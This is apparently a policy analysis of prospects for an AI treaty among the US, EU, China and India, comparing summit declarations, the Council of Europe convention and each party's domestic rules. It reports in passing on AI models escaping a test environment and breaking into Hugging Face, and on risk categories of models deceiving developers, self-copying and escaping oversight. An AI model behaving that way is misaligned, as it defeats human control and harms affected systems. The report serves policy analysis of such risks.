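# An AI agreement among the United States, the European Union, China and India: content, obstacles and prospects

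## What a four-party AI agreement would be, and what exists so far

No treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) binds the United States, the European Union, China and India together, and the four are not negotiating one. A treaty here means a written agreement between states, or between states and the EU, that creates duties under international law. Since 2023 the four have joined a series of summit declarations on AI, none of which creates a legal duty. The US and the EU have also signed a European convention on AI that is not yet in force. In September 2026 the US and China announced government talks on advanced AI. The US calls these talks the SI Dialogue.

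Each of the four matters to an AI agreement for a different reason. The US has the leading developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most of the computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in May 2025 the US held about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models, while China was second with 15%. The gap between their models is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. China also has a domestic AI chipmaker, Huawei, which gives it some independence from American suppliers.

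The EU and India matter more for their large populations and international influence than as builders of the most advanced models. The writer Dror Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, found that the US and China accounted for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The EU has a market of about 450 million people and a single AI law for its 27 member states, which foreign developers must follow to sell there. India has more than 1.4 billion people, a large workforce of software engineers and a following among developing countries. In February 2026 it became the first country of the Global South to host a global AI summit. Delegates from over 100 countries came, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank, and the Indian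 government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges.

An agreement that only limited the training of frontier models could, for now, cover almost all of that training with just the United States and China as parties. Adding the EU and India would extend it to more of the places where people buy and use AI, but would make it harder to negotiate.

### Training compute and pre-deployment testing

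Most proposals for an agreement rely on two technical ideas. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters, using many thousands of chips. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It roughly equals the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

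A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Compute thresholds appeal to treaty drafters because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. But training compute is a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

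In *pre-deployment testing*, testers try to get a model to do dangerous things before its release and record how far it gets, with its safeguards on and off. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ministers named some abilities that could pose severe risks. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists these abilities, including helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. An agreement would have to settle whether the developer, a government institute or an outside firm does the testing, since a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result.

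### The forms an agreement could take

Testing is also a convenient duty with which to compare the legal forms, because governments have already written it into texts of different kinds.

The legally weakest form of agreement is a *political commitment*, a joint statement or declaration that creates no legal duty. Leaders can adopt one at a summit without parliamentary approval. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, "including through systems for safety testing". They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring harmful capabilities, but did not commit to test models or to make companies test them.

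A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols or annexes. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) is the existing example, and its preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Under Article 16, each party must adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems" before their first use and after significant changes. This duty is legally binding, but "where appropriate" lets each party decide which systems need tests. A protocol could later narrow that choice by specifying which models must be tested, how and by whom.

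A treaty could also put all of this in its main text from the start. A hypothetical clause might read: "Each party shall prohibit the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until its national testing body has examined the model for the abilities in Annex A and sent the results to the other parties." Such wording is meant to make it clear when a government is in breach, which is also why governments avoid it.

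Treaties of either kind, and normally their protocols, need *ratification*, the domestic approval after which a signed treaty binds a party. An agreement's strictness is separate from its legal force, since a binding framework convention can require very little and a political commitment can specify exactly what each government has promised.

### The summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, all four parties and 25 other countries joined the first AI summit declaration, at Bletchley Park in Britain. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. This remains the strongest statement about the dangers of AI that all four parties have agreed to.

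The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific language, but China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, including the US but not India. India joined the ministers' statement a day later, with 26 other countries and the EU. The ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models, and planned to work with companies to identify thresholds beyond which the risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the following summit. Companies at Seoul promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. IAPS found in 2026 that several had still not published the safety frameworks they had pledged.

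The US did not sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and development; on safety, the signatories mainly noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government thought the statement lacked clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

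In February 2026 all four parties again endorsed a common text, the New Delhi Declaration. The version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Under each of its seven themes, the endorsers welcomed or noted an initiative they described as "voluntary". On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention frontier AI. IAPS noted that the US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the American endorsement is weak evidence that the United States would accept anything firmer. China, which argues for multilateral governance, sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Switzerland is to host the next summit.

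| Text | US | EU | China | India | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political commitment |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Political commitment |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Political commitment |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political commitment |
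| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political commitment |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signed | Ratified | No | No | Treaty, not in force |

The number of signatories grew over these years while the safety content shrank. A change of government in Washington between the Seoul and Paris summits partly explains this. But even before that change, China had not signed the Seoul texts, which came closest to describing a testing regime.

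### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It began preparatory work on AI rules in 2019, and its Framework Convention is the first treaty devoted to AI. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct the negotiations. The European Commission and the US dominated the talks. The Commission deliberately slowed them at first because the EU was still arguing over its own AI Act and had not yet given its officials a mandate. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

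China and India had no part in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* lists the drafters as the Council's 46 members, the EU, five observers including the US and Japan, and six other states such as Australia, Israel and Uruguay. Even in this fairly like-minded group, most governments preferred a loose text with many signatories to a strict one with few. Hoxtell points out that EU governments could accept a loose text because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the Convention contained.

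The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the duties to cover them unless a state opted out. The US would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, and wanted each state to opt in to anything more. Congress had not settled on an approach to regulating private AI, so American negotiators had little authority to promise such regulation. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the US position, which prevailed. Under Article 3, a party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures".

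The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves parties room to decide how to address private companies, and three parties' declarations differ. In the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry, Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles to private companies, Ukraine opts for other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Campaign groups objected that most of the risks come from the private sector, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always held that such a treaty should cover private actors. The objection is serious for frontier models, since private companies build nearly all of them.

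The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted to include it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services' use of AI. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The US gave way, so parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. National defence is excluded entirely, as is most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The Convention therefore largely does not cover frontier models that are still in development or run by an intelligence agency, two of the cases that a four-party safety agreement would most need to address.

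The Convention does not bind anyone yet. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The US signed it in September 2024 under President Biden, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five.

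China and India did not help to draft the Council of Europe Convention, so under Article 31 they could join only after it enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every existing party. Any party, including the US if it ratifies, could therefore keep China out. The duties of membership are light. A party must report on its measures within two years and periodically after that, it settles disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of its choice, and it can leave on a little over three months' notice.

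### Four views on what should follow

Opponents of any binding agreement think that national laws and voluntary cooperation would work better, and that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it. Others would start with the US and China, which train nearly all frontier models. They argue that terms between these two countries matter most and that other governments can join later. Supporters of an agreement open to all countries, many of whom favor working through the United Nations, answer that rules for a technology that affects everyone need the consent of more than two governments. The most demanding proposal is a treaty that limits the most capable AI systems themselves. Its advocates believe that testing and transparency will not be enough once developers can build systems that people cannot control.

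## The AI rules each of the four has at home

Governments can agree on a treaty most easily when their own laws already impose the same duties, because they then have little to change at home. As of December 2026, the four have very different rules. The EU has a single law, the AI Act, that covers frontier models. The United States has no federal law on them, so the main American rules are those of California and, from January 2027, New York. China uses administrative rules to regulate AI services offered to its public and is still preparing broader legislation. India relies on voluntary guidelines, older information technology laws and a new rule on labelling AI-generated media.

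### The European Union

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes AI *systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants, from *general-purpose models* (including frontier models), which developers can build into many systems.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The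 Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this class based on its capabilities. A developer can contest the presumption but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

The threshold is low by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 chips like the one in the earlier example would pass it in about three days.

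Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not specify which tests to run or how many days a developer has to report.

Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It names four risks that signatories must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office, a part of the Commission, a report on each model before release. They must normally bring in outside evaluators too, with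 exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

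OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign the Code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

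Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

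The new powers came just after a case that showed why governments want them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, Gao reported. Whether the AI Office can do much better depends partly on staffing. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people that month, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

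The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved most duties for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be its contact point, according to Gao. The National Law Review reported that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

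The delay suggests that technical standards would be hard to include in a four-party agreement. The EU did not finish its standards on time, even though its law was already in force and it did not have to negotiate with foreign rivals.

### The United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tests models, but under voluntary agreements with developers.

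Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September 2026, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. A draft from Senate negotiators that month would have gone further than any American rule so far. It would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft would override them for three years, and that a safety group had criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

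Earlier attempts to override the states failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order cannot itself override state laws, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

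California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

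By the time they release a new frontier model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

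New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. The amended law uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

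Neither state requires any particular test. A developer in California must follow the plan it has published, so the quality of its testing depends largely on what it put in that plan. These are still the American rules closest to the EU's. But only the federal government can sign treaties, and it has been trying to override these state rules.

### China

China has no single AI law. The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or a company's internal services, and they set no compute threshold.

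In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, a public chatbot needs the CAC's clearance before launch. China is the only one of the four parties with this kind of pre-launch clearance for general-purpose AI, and several hundred services have received it.

A technical document from February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, shows what the assessment covers. It listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group was violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. The others were discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer had to sample at least 1,000 answers to test questions and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The model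 also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A model could meet these requirements without anyone having checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers the misuse of weapons knowledge, AI-assisted cyberattacks and models that escape human control. It is guidance and carries no penalties. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, including promises to test their models.

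China's labelling rules are stricter. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people. They must also put hidden labels identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no detailed duties for developers. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. A law that kept this promise could cover development before release, which the 2023 Measures leave out. The timing is uncertain, however, because the State Council,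 China's cabinet, put an AI law on its work plan in 2023 and none has passed.

### India

India's voluntary AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025, set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas. In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could handle most AI risks and that India did not yet need a single AI law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

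India's government changed its position on AI regulation in October 2026. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper on the subject within a month. He said the paper would focus on safety, but that legislation alone could not govern AI and industry must take the main responsibility for the risks (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law, and urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

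The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India therefore has no draft duties for frontier developers to compare with those of the other three. This makes it hard to predict what India would accept in a treaty, but India also has less existing law to defend. An international agreement reached soon could shape India's own rules.

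Two binding Indian rules already apply to AI. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to require services that create realistic synthetic audio, images or video to label them visibly and embed information about their origin. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post. Since 2022, companies have also had to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team.

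### The duties compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Entries for New York describe duties that start in January 2027.

| Duty | EU | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required for models with systemic risk | No federal duty; California requires developers to follow their own published plans | Security assessment before public launch, mainly of content | No duty |
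| Published safety plan | Under the voluntary Code, a framework goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | No federal duty; California requires large developers to publish one, as will New York | No legal duty; some companies have made voluntary commitments | No duty |
| Incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No federal duty; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if life is in danger; 72 hours in New York | 1 to 4 hours for serious cyber incidents, under general cybersecurity rules | 6 hours for cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems |
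| Labelling | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content; visible labels on deepfakes | No federal duty; California has a law for large services | Visible and hidden labels | Visible labels and embedded data on realistic audio and images |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for model developers | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Suspension of the service; fines under cybersecurity and data laws | No frontier-specific penalties; platforms can lose legal protection |

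The four's rules are most alike on labelling. The EU, China and India all require some AI-generated media to carry both a label people can notice and data software can read. Chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). By then, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on labelling. Generators already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. California passed a similar law for AI services with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment set its start for 2 August 2026. The four could probably agree on a common marking format without much new legislation. A common format would help people recognise deepfakes but do almost nothing about models that can plan cyberattacks.

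The rules on the dangers of frontier models overlap most between the EU and California. Both require large developers to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. China's governance framework covers the same three dangers, but developers are not legally required to follow it. The EU can fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

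Compute thresholds look easier to reconcile than they are. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the American states' 10²⁶, and a developer can argue its way out of the European one. The 100,000-chip cluster that passes the EU's threshold in three days needs about 29 days to reach California's. Neither number would have caught DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention soon after its release in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token:

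6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission could still have designated such a model because of its capabilities, but California's law has no similar provision.

### Shared words with different meanings

*Safety* is the word most likely to mislead negotiators. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and official texts use it to cover technical failures, cyber defence and political stability. When the CAC assesses a chatbot's safety, it checks, among other things, whether the chatbot will criticise the political system. American and European evaluators of frontier safety would not test for that, and the US government would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech if it made a company do so. If an agreement required each party to accept the others' "safety tests", it would therefore need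 to list the dangers those tests cover.

*Incident* also has several meanings, and the laws differ on who must report one. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and copies its files without injuring anyone. In the EU, the model's developer would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach if it had signed the Code. In California, the same developer might have nothing to report, because the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. In India and China, the company whose servers were attacked would have to report within hours, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone which one. All four governments could truthfully say they have incident reporting, but only the EU and California would be likely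 to learn about a dangerous model from its developer.

In the EU, *transparency* covers labels on AI-generated content and the documents that developers must prepare about their models. Some of those documents are seen only by regulators and business customers. In California's SB 53, it mainly means telling the public how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a treaty required "transparency" without defining it, a party could comply by labelling AI-generated videos instead of disclosing dangerous capabilities.

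The laws also differ on when their duties begin. China's 2023 Measures apply once a service is open to the public, and most of the EU's duties apply only once a model is placed on the market. California, by contrast, also requires its large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. This difference matters more as companies use their strongest models for their own research before selling them, or without selling them at all. An agreement that included only the duties common to all four would leave those models out.

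## The case against a binding agreement

The Trump administration is the most important opponent of a binding agreement, since a four-party treaty would need an American signature. Its officials mostly accept that AI carries some risks, but they argue that the US can manage them best by staying ahead of China, and that each country should write its own rules.

### The administration's statements in 2026

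Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, who led the US delegation to New Delhi in February, made the argument most fully. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said AI governance "must be local" and advised governments not to join efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

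Kratsios did want some regulation at home. He said rules that safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust, and that the administration was helping Congress write a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship. None of these aims concerns the catastrophic dangers that all four parties acknowledged at Bletchley.

Those dangers became a political issue in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. A day later he called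 the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said AI development should remain "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

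Trump sounded more open to domestic rules after Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not put the US in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, though Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear how far he would go.

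On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then said he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, gives the phrase as "any form of robust regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) both give it as "globalist regulation". Either wording would rule out a binding treaty with strict duties. Opposition to all "robust" regulation would also rule out a strong American law, and would be hard to reconcile with the guardrails remark of eleven days earlier, while opposition to "globalist"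 regulation would leave Congress free to act.

The administration softened its tone on domestic rules over the autumn but remained just as opposed to global ones. It is still willing to talk, and has agreed to hold the SI Dialogue with China.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, as a leader. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) puts the number of leaders at four.

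Trump said the Force would coordinate the federal government's work so that the US leads in AI, and would protect and improve American lives. It would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not say what powers it would have. It could become the office that tests frontier models and deals with foreign governments about them, or remain a committee that promotes the industry. Clayton's leadership suggests that the administration sees AI largely as a matter of national security, which could make it harder for the US to share test results with China.

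### Rules that slow only the leader

Trump mainly argues that the US would lose its lead if it restricted AI. He said of the campaign against AI and data centers that "the only one that is happy about it is China". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat".

The argument is strongest against a limit on training compute. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP when the largest American run had just reached that level and the largest Chinese run had used a third as much. Although the cap would be the same for both countries, American developers could not increase their training compute, while Chinese developers could triple theirs before reaching it.

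Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions. That is wrong in general, since Chinese chatbots, unlike American ones, need clearance before launch. He is closer to the truth on catastrophic risks, because Chinese law does not require developers to test for them.

Altman replied that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that AI companies needed their government's help with international coordination. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, proposed that the US and China slow down together. Both were calling for international action, which Trump's case largely leaves out because it is mostly about rules that the US would adopt alone. A treaty would bind China as well, and a duty to test models or report incidents would reduce the leading country's advantage far less than a cap would.

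How much the US would lose depends on how fast Chinese developers would close the gap with an agreement and without one. The best American models are only slightly ahead, but the American advantage in computing power is much larger. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes analysts who give the US two to three years to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. Harding wants the US to keep its *export controls* (national limits on selling listed technology abroad) on advanced chips and to reject any agreement that weakens them. The administration has been tightening such controls. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to stop companies in several countries from giving Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would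 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

### Cheating by a closed state

Harding doubts that "any non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails will meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He points to the promises China made at the Beijing summit in May 2026. China's soybean purchases picked up only in late summer, and a deal to buy Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart by July. He would judge summits by what China carries out afterwards, not by how many agreements the leaders announce.

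An American company that broke an AI agreement would risk exposure by journalists, courts or employees like Coxon, who took his concerns to national television. A Chinese developer or a state laboratory would run less of that risk, so the US could end up complying with a treaty that China ignored.

Harding's examples only partly support his argument. Outsiders can see whether a country is buying soybeans, so his evidence shows that China may be slow to keep a promise, not that it can hide a breach. Distrust of the US also hindered the Boeing deal, since Beijing reportedly feared that Washington could later restrict support for the aircraft. An objection to unverifiable guardrails does not apply to an agreement that the parties can verify. The main question is therefore whether outsiders could detect a large training run, or a dangerous model that a government had chosen not to report.

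### Rules that go out of date

Treaties take years to complete, which is slow for a technology that changes within months. The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention before chatbots were in wide use, and the convention is still not in force. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He was arguing for slower development, but his timetable also supports the case against a treaty. If he is right about the pace, a treaty begun in 2027 would probably come too late for the danger it was meant to address.

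A compute threshold shows how a rule can age. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, and a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models of that size seem dangerous. Three years later, an equally capable model would need only:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than 4% of the threshold, so the treaty would not cover the model. Meanwhile, as chips became cheaper and more plentiful, more developers of ordinary models would exceed the threshold. The treaty would therefore miss some dangerous models and impose duties on harmless ones.

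Definitions also become outdated. Most proposals from 2023 and 2024 focused on testing a model before its release, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment.

Kratsios prefers to regulate AI sector by sector and to make "smart updates to existing frameworks" as the technology changes. New rules would then develop from existing ones, and companies could plan for them. But national rules can be slow too, as Congress's inaction and the delays to the AI Act show.

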